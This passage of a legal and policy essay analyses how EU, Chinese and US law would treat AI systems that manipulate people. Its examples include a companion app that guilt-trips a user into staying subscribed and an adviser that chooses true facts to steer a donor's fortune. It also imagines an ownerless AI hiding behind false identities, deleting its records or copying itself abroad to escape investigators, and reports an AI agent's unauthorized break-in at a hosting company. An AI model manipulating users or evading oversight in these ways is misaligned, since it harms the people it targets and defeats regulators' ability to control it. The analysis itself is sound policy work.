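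The original proposal covered only subliminal techniques, which work below a person's awareness. Amendments from the European Parliament led to a wider ban that also covers manipulative and deceptive techniques, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The EU amended Article 5 in July 2026 but did not change the wording of either manipulation ban, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks every change. The additions concern AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. They take effect on December 2, 2026 (Radel-Cormann, *The 2026 revision of the AI Act*, 2026).

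The Act leaves most of the important terms in the manipulation bans undefined. *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) explains how the European Commission interprets them. This interpretation isn't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

Article 5(1)(a) applies only if a regulator can show that someone marketed or used an AI system that used a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. The technique must have aimed to distort someone's behavior substantially, or have had that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also have led them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and that decision must have caused significant harm or been reasonably likely to. The Commission wants regulators to read the bans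 narrowly because it considers violations the most serious interference with other people's freedoms and because they carry the Act's highest fines.

### Which techniques count

The Commission's examples of subliminal techniques include images shown too briefly to notice and speech hidden under other sounds. They also include misdirection, in which an AI draws someone's attention to one thing so that they overlook another.

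A purposefully manipulative technique is one that is designed, or objectively aims, to influence people in a way that undermines their free choice. The European Commission gives the example of an AI that uses someone's personal data to write highly persuasive messages aimed at that person. The law can treat a technique as manipulative even if the person knows what the AI is trying to do, as long as they can't resist it.

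The ban can apply even if no human intends the manipulation, despite the word "purposefully." An AI can learn manipulative techniques from its training data or because people rate the results highly. The founder's adviser could therefore fall under the ban even if its developer had only rewarded it for changing minds. But the Commission would excuse incidental manipulation if the provider has taken suitable precautions.

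Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information, as when a chatbot imitates a relative's voice to ask for money. A chatbot that simply gets facts wrong usually isn't deceptive in this sense if its maker has warned users, built in safeguards and kept it away from sensitive uses such as health and elections. A company that trains a model to persuade might find it hard to rely on this exception, since the most persuasive models in the *Levers* study often made false claims.

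The Commission also thinks that clearly labeling chatbots and deepfakes reduces the risk of deception. But in experiments, labels did little to weaken persuasion, so they may help the provider's legal position more than they help the owner.

### When a decision is impaired

In the European Commission's view, to make an informed decision a person has to understand her options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI might be affecting her behavior. An AI that changes her mind breaks the law only if it reduces that understanding, or her freedom to act on it, by more than a minor amount.

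Regulators normally ask how an average member of the targeted group would respond, a test borrowed from consumer law. When the manipulation is highly personalized, the Commission allows them to consider the actual person instead. Without this exception, the law could miss a message written for one billionaire, which might have no effect on anybody else. Regulators can also act before the manipulation has worked, if it is likely to work.

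True statements can count as prohibited manipulation. The Court of Justice has held in consumer cases that accurate information can mislead people if a seller presents it in a way that distorts their decision.

The ban can apply to a system with harmful effects even if its provider meant well. The Commission gives the example of a wellness chatbot that pushes some users to exercise without rest or water until one has a heart attack. The provider wanted to make people healthier, but the ban would still apply if the provider had taken no suitable precautions.

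### How much harm is enough

Harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic, and it can fall on someone other than the person the AI influenced. The Act sets no threshold in euros. The European Commission tells regulators to look at how severe the harm is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether the harm builds up over time. Harm that lasts or can't be reversed typically qualifies. A provider isn't responsible for harm it could not reasonably have foreseen, such as depression caused by events in a user's life that the provider didn't know about.

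The Act does not list a loss of influence over the long-run future as a harm. If a rival converts an owner, a regulator would have to describe what happened as a listed harm to the owner or to somebody else.

The bans added in 2026 don't require proof of harm in each case. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) describes sexual images made without consent as a form of abuse in themselves. A regulator can look at such an image and ask whether the person in it agreed. Manipulation leaves no such evidence, since the forty facts that converted the founder look like any other forty facts. Without its harm requirement, the manipulation ban could cover much ordinary advertising.

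### Who counts as vulnerable

Article 5(1)(b) prohibits AI that exploits a person's vulnerability, substantially distorts their behavior, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It applies even if the AI uses no manipulative technique and doesn't impair the person's ability to make an informed decision. Legislators assumed that the people this provision protects are already less able to resist.

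The vulnerability must come from age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation, such as extreme poverty or belonging to an ethnic minority. The European Commission includes some temporary situations, such as unemployment or heavy debt, but leaves out loneliness because anyone can be lonely. An AI that exploits loneliness can still break Article 5(1)(a). Legislators didn't have great wealth in mind either, even though it makes a person a much more attractive target.

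### What remains lawful

The European Commission contrasts manipulation with lawful persuasion. A lawful persuader is open about its aims, gives people relevant and accurate information, and helps them judge it for themselves. It can appeal to emotion as well as reason. Consent can also make a suspicious technique acceptable, as in one of the Commission's examples, where an AI uses subliminal cues to teach a language to people who know about the cues and have agreed to them.

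Advertising isn't manipulative in itself, even when AI tailors it to the reader. Many systems fall between this ideal of persuasion and what the Act bans. A chatbot can be sneaky, one-sided and irritating without breaking Article 5, as long as it isn't reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

### Fines

National market surveillance authorities, which also deal with unsafe products, enforce both bans. They can act on their own initiative, and anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to them. So the founder's accountant could report the adviser even if the founder was delighted with it.

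The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher for companies with a turnover above €500 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower figure applies, so an app maker with a turnover of €10 million would pay at most €700,000.

### A lonely subscriber

Suppose a 45-year-old man who lives alone pays €25 a month for a companion app. Whenever he tries to cancel, the companion says it will be heartbroken without him. He gives in each time, and over the next two years he pays another €600.

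The company has clearly put an AI system on the market. The pleading is probably a purposefully manipulative technique, because it works through guilt and gives him no information about whether the app is worth €25. He had already decided to cancel, which is good evidence that the pleading changed his decision. The company would reply that he simply remembered how much he liked his companion.

Whether the app breaks the ban depends on how much harm it does. A loss of €600 over two years is unlikely to be significant for most people, so the app probably doesn't break it. The answer would be different if he became so dependent that he stopped sleeping or thought about suicide. The European Commission gives nearly the same example of a banned app, a companion that makes users emotionally dependent and encourages behavior resembling addiction. It also describes an app that the ban doesn't cover,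 which is human-like and engaging but isn't likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy attachment.

Proving psychological harm may be difficult. Even the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues detected no effect of warm chatbots on emotional health. Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act wouldn't help a lonely user because it doesn't cover loneliness, though it might if he were 15 or heavily in debt and the app exploited his age or debt.

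He has a better chance under the EU's consumer law, which bans misleading and aggressive sales practices without requiring significant harm. The EU's Digital Services Act also prohibits "dark patterns," designs that trick or pressure people into choices they don't want to make, but only on online platforms.

### A year of true statements

Suppose a rival supplies the foundation's founder with an AI adviser. The adviser sends her true statements about the rival's project every week for a year, each chosen for its likely effect on her. She then gives the project $1 billion.

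If the adviser told her at the start whom it worked for and what it wanted, this is almost certainly lawful persuasion, because she knew she was hearing one side and had a year to ask for the other side.

Suppose instead that the adviser posed as neutral. It made no false claims about the project, but a regulator could argue that posing as neutral was deceptive, call the choice of facts misdirection, or point to the way the adviser tailored its messages to her. One of these arguments would probably succeed. The rival's objective is also easy to establish, since the rival built the adviser to change what she did with her money.

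Harm is harder to prove than the size of the gift suggests. The foundation has lost a billion dollars, probably for good, but people often give money away, and she may insist that this was the best use she has ever made of hers. The regulator could argue that the harm fell on the charities she would otherwise have funded. It would then have to show which charities those were and that the rival could have foreseen their loss.

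The case probably depends on whether her decision was impaired. In the adviser's favor, everything it said about the project was true, and she had staff, other sources and plenty of time. But she didn't know that someone had chosen the facts to move her, which the Commission thinks an informed person should understand. Because regulators are supposed to read the ban narrowly, I expect the case would fail unless they obtained the adviser's records. If the records showed that it held back facts it predicted would change her mind, the case would be much stronger.

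The founder's age could matter too. Being 75 isn't enough by itself, but if the adviser had exploited a decline in her memory or judgment, the regulator could use Article 5(1)(b) and wouldn't have to prove that the adviser impaired her decision.

The ban also concerns people's decisions rather than their values. If the adviser had changed her values but she hadn't yet acted on them, the regulator would have to show that a harmful decision was reasonably likely to follow.

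### China's rules on human-like chatbots

China regulates emotional dependence more directly. Its Interim Measures on human-like AI services came into force on July 15, 2026. Five government agencies issued them, including the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* lists emotional dependency, psychological harm and the exploitation of vulnerable users among the risks the authorities had identified.

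According to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence*, Article 19 requires providers to give users a convenient way to leave, and Article 13 requires them to identify risks to users promptly and respond. The lonely subscriber's app might break Article 19 with its first plea for him to stay, before he had lost anything. In the EU, a regulator could not act until significant harm was at least likely.

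The Cyberspace Administration's concerns are clearer in a draft it published in December 2025. The draft would have barred providers from damaging users' mental health through emotional manipulation, using "emotional traps" to lead them into unreasonable decisions, or designing services to addict people or replace their social lives. It had no legal force, but few laws elsewhere have come so close to describing how an AI companion might get its owner to include it in their will.

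The measures bind providers of "emotional interaction services," as Duball calls them in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*, so whether they apply depends on how an AI behaves. They may cover an adviser that befriends the founder, but probably not one that sends her a dry weekly memo.

### American state laws

California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on January 1, 2026. Operators must tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts. If they know a user is a minor, they must remind the user every three hours to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

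An earlier version of the bill would also have required operators to take reasonable steps to avoid rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, a technique that makes slot machines hard to leave. Legislators removed this requirement before passing the bill. As a result, the law does little to protect the lonely subscriber, who is an adult and knows that his companion is an AI.

A Texas law that also took effect on January 1, 2026 bans developing or deploying AI in a way intended to make people harm themselves, harm others or commit crimes. Keeping a subscription and funding a project are both legal, so neither test case comes close to breaking it. Since November 2025, New York has required companion apps to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a human.

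Just Security criticizes American state laws as fragmented and focused on children and suicide. It recommends that the United States treat emotional dependency as a risk for people of all ages, ideally through federal law.

| Law | Who is bound | Conduct covered | Intent or harm | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 5(1)(a) | Providers and professional users of AI | Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that impair a decision | Significant harm must be at least reasonably likely; intent isn't needed | National market surveillance authorities |
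| EU, Article 5(1)(b) | Providers and professional users of AI | Exploiting age, disability or a social or economic situation | Significant harm must be at least reasonably likely; intent isn't needed | National market surveillance authorities |
| China | Providers of human-like interaction services | Failing to protect users from risks or let them leave easily | The duty to let users leave requires neither | The Cyberspace Administration and other agencies |
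| California | Operators of companion chatbots | Failing to disclose that the chatbot is an AI, prevent suicide or protect minors | Intent isn't needed, but a person who sues must have been injured | Injured people, through the courts |
| Texas | Developers and deployers of AI | Encouraging self-harm, violence or crime | Intent is needed; harm isn't | The state attorney general |
| New York | Operators of AI companions | Failing to give reminders or respond to suicidal thoughts | Neither | The state attorney general |

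### The planned Digital Fairness Act

The EU may soon make it easier to act against the subscriber's app. The Commission has been preparing a Digital Fairness Act, and its public consultation in 2025 covered dark patterns, addictive design and unfair personalization. If the act banned addictive design without requiring significant harm, it would remove the main obstacle in the subscriber's case. The European Parliament and the member states' governments would have to agree on a text first, which usually takes more than a year.

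EU consumer law would probably protect the founder less, because it covers people acting outside their trade or profession. Someone who directs a $10 billion foundation may not count as a consumer when she decides where its money goes.

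## Whether the laws would reach a strategic rival

The fines in the EU's AI Act are better suited to deterring companies that manipulate people for profit than rivals that do it to gain power. Suppose a company with a turnover of €1 billion has a 2% chance of converting the foundation's founder and gaining her $10 billion. The attempt is worth $200 million on average, and the maximum fine is €70 million, so the company would gain on average even if it were certain to be caught. In practice, a regulator would need authority over the rival, and would have to identify it, prove a violation and find a remedy before the rival's gains became permanent.

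### A foreign intelligence service

Suppose a foreign intelligence service secretly runs the founder's adviser. The AI Act covers providers and deployers outside the EU if people use their system's output inside it, so being abroad doesn't by itself exempt the service. But the Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, whoever uses it, mainly because the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states. Lawyers could dispute whether this exemption protects a foreign service that manipulates Europeans, but the service is unlikely to cooperate with a regulator either way. The exemption matters more for European governments, whose security agencies could use manipulative AI without breaking Article 5, although human rights law would still bind them.

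Investigators can often tell which country an operation comes from but not who ordered it. OpenAI traced one group of ChatGPT accounts to what was probably a private Chinese firm working for provincial governments, but could not establish who employed the people behind a second group (*PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, 2026). OpenAI also did not name the ultimate operators of two later campaigns, from Russia and Iran, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*. The Russian operators had asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for, which makes their own records unreliable evidence.

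The best proof has come from a careless user. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. Later that month, the user asked it to polish a status report on the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without its help. The user's reports also mentioned Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately. A more careful user would have polished the reports with one of those models, and OpenAI would not have seen them.

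Even strong evidence may not lead to punishment. In 2018, American prosecutors charged 13 Russians over interference in the 2016 election, but none has stood trial. Banning accounts is quicker, but operators can return. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian operation that came back a year after the company exposed it and also used other companies' AI tools.

Before an election, a day's delay may be too long. On October 20, 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably made with AI falsely accused Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, more than 850,000 people watched it in its first day, before X suspended the account that posted it. By the next morning, Google's and Microsoft's chatbots were repeating the accusation.

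### How far known operations got

OpenAI rates many of these operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1, for activity that stays on a single platform, to 6. The amount of work behind an operation is a poor guide to its rating. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a supposed think tank, the International Burke Institute, with its own index of national sovereignty and a list of famous experts. OpenAI found that 34 of the 36 articles it checked were copied from elsewhere. Few people saw the posts that promoted the articles.

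| Operation | Measured reach | What was done | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese campaign against Takaichi | At most 108 views for a meme on one site; single-digit views on YouTube | OpenAI banned the user; by the user's count, platforms removed almost 200 accounts within days | OpenAI |
| "Fish Food," Russian social media comments | From 57 to over 150,000 views per post; level 3 | OpenAI banned the accounts | OpenAI |
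| "No Bell," Russian articles about Africa | About 3,000 followers for one Facebook page; articles on mainstream news sites; level 4 | OpenAI banned the account and Meta removed the pages | OpenAI |
| Chinese posts about American data centers and tariffs | Little or no engagement; level 1 | OpenAI banned the accounts | OpenAI |
| International Burke Institute, linked to Russia | Few views for most posts; 10,000 to 20,000 followers for typical Telegram channels; level 3 | OpenAI banned the accounts | OpenAI |
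| "Dark Clark," Russian operation in Latin America | Public comments by politicians in several countries; level 5 | OpenAI banned the accounts and informed authorities | CNA |
| "Bogus Bylines," Iranian articles by fake journalists | Nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets | OpenAI banned the accounts and informed authorities | CNA |
| Fake video of Talarico | Over 850,000 views in a day | X suspended the account | Council on Foreign Relations |

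Distribution seems to have mattered more than AI-written text. One "Fish Food" prompt produced seven posts. The most-viewed came from an account with more than 600,000 followers, and the least-viewed came from one with 827. "Dark Clark" spread furthest through people who didn't know they were helping. According to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the operators said they had posed as a Peruvian education authority and tricked schools into holding events that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. A Polish news report about one event led a far-right member of the European Parliament to suggest banning Bandera's supporters from entering the country.

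Views and followers don't show whether anyone changed their mind. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, notes that whether such campaigns influence public opinion is still an open question. Developers can report only the operations they catch. These campaigns also used AI mainly to write posts, translations and reports, so their small reach is weak evidence about what an AI trained to persuade people in long private conversations could do.

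One case looks more like an approach to the founder. Accounts that probably came from China used ChatGPT to write emails that flattered American state officials and policy analysts about their experience and offered them well-paid consulting work. OpenAI could not tell whether the emails were sent, and found no evidence that anyone replied.

### Laws on foreign influence

Some laws depend on who is behind a message, so nobody has to prove manipulation. The US Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 requires people who do certain political, publicity or fundraising work in the United States for a foreign government, company or other foreign principal to register and disclose their payments. If a foreign state paid someone in New York to persuade the founder to fund its projects, that person would probably have to register, and her accountant could look up the registration. If an AI wrote to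 her from abroad instead, there might be nobody in the country who had to register.

A secret agent won't register either, but failing to register is easier to prove than manipulation. In 2024, prosecutors used the act against two employees of the Russian broadcaster RT, whom they accused of secretly funding American commentators. But in February 2025, the Justice Department told prosecutors to limit criminal charges under the act to conduct that resembles traditional espionage.

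The United States can require disclosure much more easily than it can ban foreign propaganda. In 1965, the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office delivered communist propaganda from abroad only to people who asked for it. The Court held that the First Amendment's protection of free speech also covered the addressees' right to receive it. However, federal law bans most foreigners from spending money to support or oppose candidates, and in 2012 the Supreme Court affirmed a ruling that upheld this ban. That ruling left foreigners free to pay for messages about political issues.

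The EU also limits foreign money before votes. Mondaq explains that in the last three months before an election or referendum, providers of political advertising services can work only for sponsors who declare that they meet certain conditions, such as being an EU citizen. The rule covers consultancies, influencers and data brokers as well as advertising platforms. According to Freshfields' *Political Advertising Regulation (PAR)*, each advertisement must also disclose its sponsor and cost, and a public archive will keep online advertisements for seven years, which gives investigators an unusually good record of who paid to persuade whom.

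But the regulation applies only to political advertising. Osborne Clarke notes that it doesn't cover an advertisement's content or views that people express in a personal capacity. A rival could use fake accounts made to look like those of ordinary voters, or pay through a European front that makes a false declaration. An adviser that talks privately to the founder about her endowment isn't advertising to voters.

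### A company with nothing in Europe

Suppose the adviser comes from a company with no offices, staff or money in the EU. The company is easy to identify because its name is on the product. Proving manipulation is harder because the adviser's records are on servers abroad, but an employee could report it through the confidential whistleblower tool described in Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

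A regulator can fine such a company but may never collect the money. In 2024, the Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company, €30.5 million. The company replied that it had no place of business or customers in the EU and that the decision was unenforceable. Regulators have more power over a company that needs European app stores, banks or customers, because they can cut off its access. Doing so takes time, though, and the founder might keep using the adviser's website after the app leaves the app stores.

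The company's home government may also defend it. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that after the EU announced an €890 million fine for Google, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and warned of serious consequences. That fine came under a different law, but a regulator trying to punish an American AI company faces the same pressure.

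### A citizen who breaks no law

A domestic rival is the easiest to find and punish, but it may do nothing illegal. Suppose an American billionaire wants as much of the world's wealth as possible to go into growth. His AI tells the founder that it works for him and gives her only true facts. This would almost certainly be lawful persuasion in Europe. In the United States, the First Amendment would probably protect it, because courts protect one-sided political and philosophical arguments as strongly as balanced ones.

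American law does not even prohibit all lies. In 2012, the Supreme Court struck down a law against falsely claiming to have won military medals, holding that statements don't lose First Amendment protection just because they are false. Fraud remains illegal, so the billionaire could not sell her a nonexistent mine. In 2025, a federal judge struck down, on First Amendment grounds, a California law against deceptive AI-made election content. A law against "manipulative" arguments would be harder to defend, since it might cover true statements.

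Courts have not decided whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. In May 2025, a federal judge hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide declined to treat Character.AI's output as speech so early in the case. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a higher court could rule on the question. Even if chatbots have no right to speak, the founder may have a right to receive their output.

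If the billionaire's AI went further and exploited her trust, her relatives or trustees might ask a court to cancel the gift. Courts in many countries can undo gifts obtained through undue influence, meaning the abuse of a position of trust. This remedy suits the problem better than a fine because it returns the money. But the relatives or trustees would usually have to sue after she had made the gift, possibly against her wishes, and she might be the billionaire's best witness.

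### An AI that nobody owns

Suppose an AI rents servers under a false name, pays in cryptocurrency and pursues growth for itself. Nobody can fine or imprison the AI. The AI Act binds providers and deployers, and only a person, company or public body can be either. The model's original developer might be liable, but may have broken no law if someone else downloaded the model, retrained it and set it running.

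Investigators could still get records from the company that hosts the AI's servers. If the AI wrote down its plans, those records might even be easier to read than evidence about a person. But an AI that expected an investigation could delete its plans or copy itself to another country before a court order arrived.

The first test of this kind was easier because regulators knew which company to question. Soares describes how an AI agent powered by two OpenAI models unexpectedly broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. The agent acted without authorization. A European association of small technology firms complained that Europe had still not responded.

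An ownerless AI's one legal weakness is that it can't own property. To accept the founder's gift, it would need a company or person to hold the money, and a court could freeze that account without deciding what the AI intended. American courts can already order the forfeiture of property linked to certain crimes without convicting anybody. However, the people fronting for the AI might not know whom they were working for. "Dark Clark" hired researchers in Latin America for its fake think tank, and OpenAI believes they did the work in good faith.

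### What regulators have done so far

No regulator appears to have announced a fine or order under either of the EU's manipulation bans by early November 2026, 21 months after they took effect. One reason is that the Commission's AI Office and national authorities began enforcing the AI Act only in August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

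Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the AI Office took its first formal step on August 29, when it sent legally binding questions to developers of general-purpose models. Some questions covered safety, security and monitoring after release, and others, sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and training data. The AI Office could eventually use these investigatory powers against manipulation, because the Act requires developers of the most advanced models to address it as a risk of large-scale harm.

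Regulators have used older laws against companion apps. In 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the maker of Replika, €5 million for privacy violations, including inadequate age checks. That September, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children. These actions might make companion apps safer, but neither dealt with an adult giving away her fortune.

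Developers have done much more than regulators about influence operations. By October 2025, OpenAI had reported more than 40 networks, a count that includes scams and cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and the Florida radio station WDBO counts nine influence operations among them. A developer can ban an account without going to court, but it can't arrest anyone or recover money. It also decides for itself what to look for and what to publish.

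### Whether a ban ties the wrong hands

Prohibitions could make things worse if human-centered groups obey them and rivals don't. The campaign against Takaichi went ahead after ChatGPT refused to help, while an honest campaigner might have given up. In a clearer example, Google and Meta stopped selling political advertisements in the EU in 2025 because they considered the EU's rules on them unworkable. This deprived honest campaigns of a way to reach voters without hindering operators of fake accounts.

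The earlier model of conversion shows how much this could matter. If the coalition and the rival both convert people at a rate of 10%, and converts keep their resources, the coalition still has 94% of all influence after 50 years. Suppose a ban halves the coalition's rate. The coalition would then have 81% if the rival ignored the ban, and 97% if the ban halved the rival's rate too. The coalition would do better with the ban as long as it reduced the rival's rate by at least a third.

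Those figures probably overstate how much honest groups would lose. A ban on manipulation would still let them persuade, and Akbulut and colleagues found that AI was often about as persuasive without instructions to manipulate as with them. A coalition could lose much more if officials applied a vague ban to unpopular arguments, or if companies avoided the subject altogether, as Google and Meta did.

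The law might slow a rival by a third, depending on how much the rival needs companies that obey it. Anthropic told reporters that it may see an influence operation "while the operation is still being built," before any social media platform can. Platforms control how widely posts spread, which made one "Fish Food" post thousands of times more visible than another. A law that binds a few developers and platforms can therefore obstruct a rival that would never obey it.

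These companies are a weaker barrier to persuasion than they might be to other dangerous uses of AI. The *Levers* study showed that a rival can train a small open model to persuade, so it may not need a leading developer's model. Myers reports in *Tech giants try to stem flow of US midterm election disinformation* that OpenAI and Anthropic set up "war rooms" for the 2026 elections, but that Meta and other platforms had cut the teams that police false election content. The Trump administration had also dismantled government teams that countered election interference.

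Laws that bind suppliers would therefore be most effective against mass campaigns and least effective against a private approach to one owner, because a rival that runs its own model and writes to the founder directly needs neither ChatGPT nor a platform. Relying on suppliers also gives them power over everyone else. WDBO quotes a critic who objected to AI companies making "value judgments at societal scale" without democratic oversight.

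Laws on property could protect the founder better. Governments could require a waiting period and independent approval before anyone irrevocably gives a large fortune to a system that no person controls. A court could enforce this without deciding whether presenting forty true facts was manipulation, and the law would raise fewer free-speech problems because it would restrict transfers rather than arguments. It would also give a majority a lawful way to stop a minority from accumulating resources. But no transfer law would stop a convert from keeping her fortune and spending it on the rival's goals.

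### What an international agreement would have to add

A foreign rival could avoid one country's transfer law by moving the money through another. An agreement between states could require each to freeze suspicious transfers quickly and enforce the others' court orders. It could also require companies that rent out large amounts of computing power to verify their customers' identities, since an ownerless AI needs computers to run on.

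States would also have to restrict themselves. The first binding international treaty on AI, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2024, doesn't require them to apply it to national security activities and excludes national defense entirely. An agreement with the same exemptions would not cover the intelligence service that runs the founder's adviser.

In 1936, the League of Nations produced a convention against radio broadcasts that incited people in other countries to revolt or spread false news likely to harm international understanding, but Germany, Italy and Japan did not join. A treaty on manipulative AI could likewise fail to bind the states most likely to use such AI, unless members gave outsiders a reason to join, such as access to computer chips or markets.

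Agreeing on what to ban would be difficult too, because some governments would like to treat all foreign criticism as manipulation. States might find it easier to ban specific acts, such as secretly running a foreigner's AI adviser or impersonating another country's officials. They would still need a shared way to decide who was responsible in order to enforce these bans. Developers, hosting companies and banks each hold part of the evidence, so the agreement would have to let investigators combine it before operators delete it.

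A state can run a persuasive model on ordinary hardware without anyone outside noticing, so inspectors can't count such models the way they count missiles. Members would therefore have to rely heavily on whistleblowers and on complaints, including those from a converted owner's accountant or trustees.
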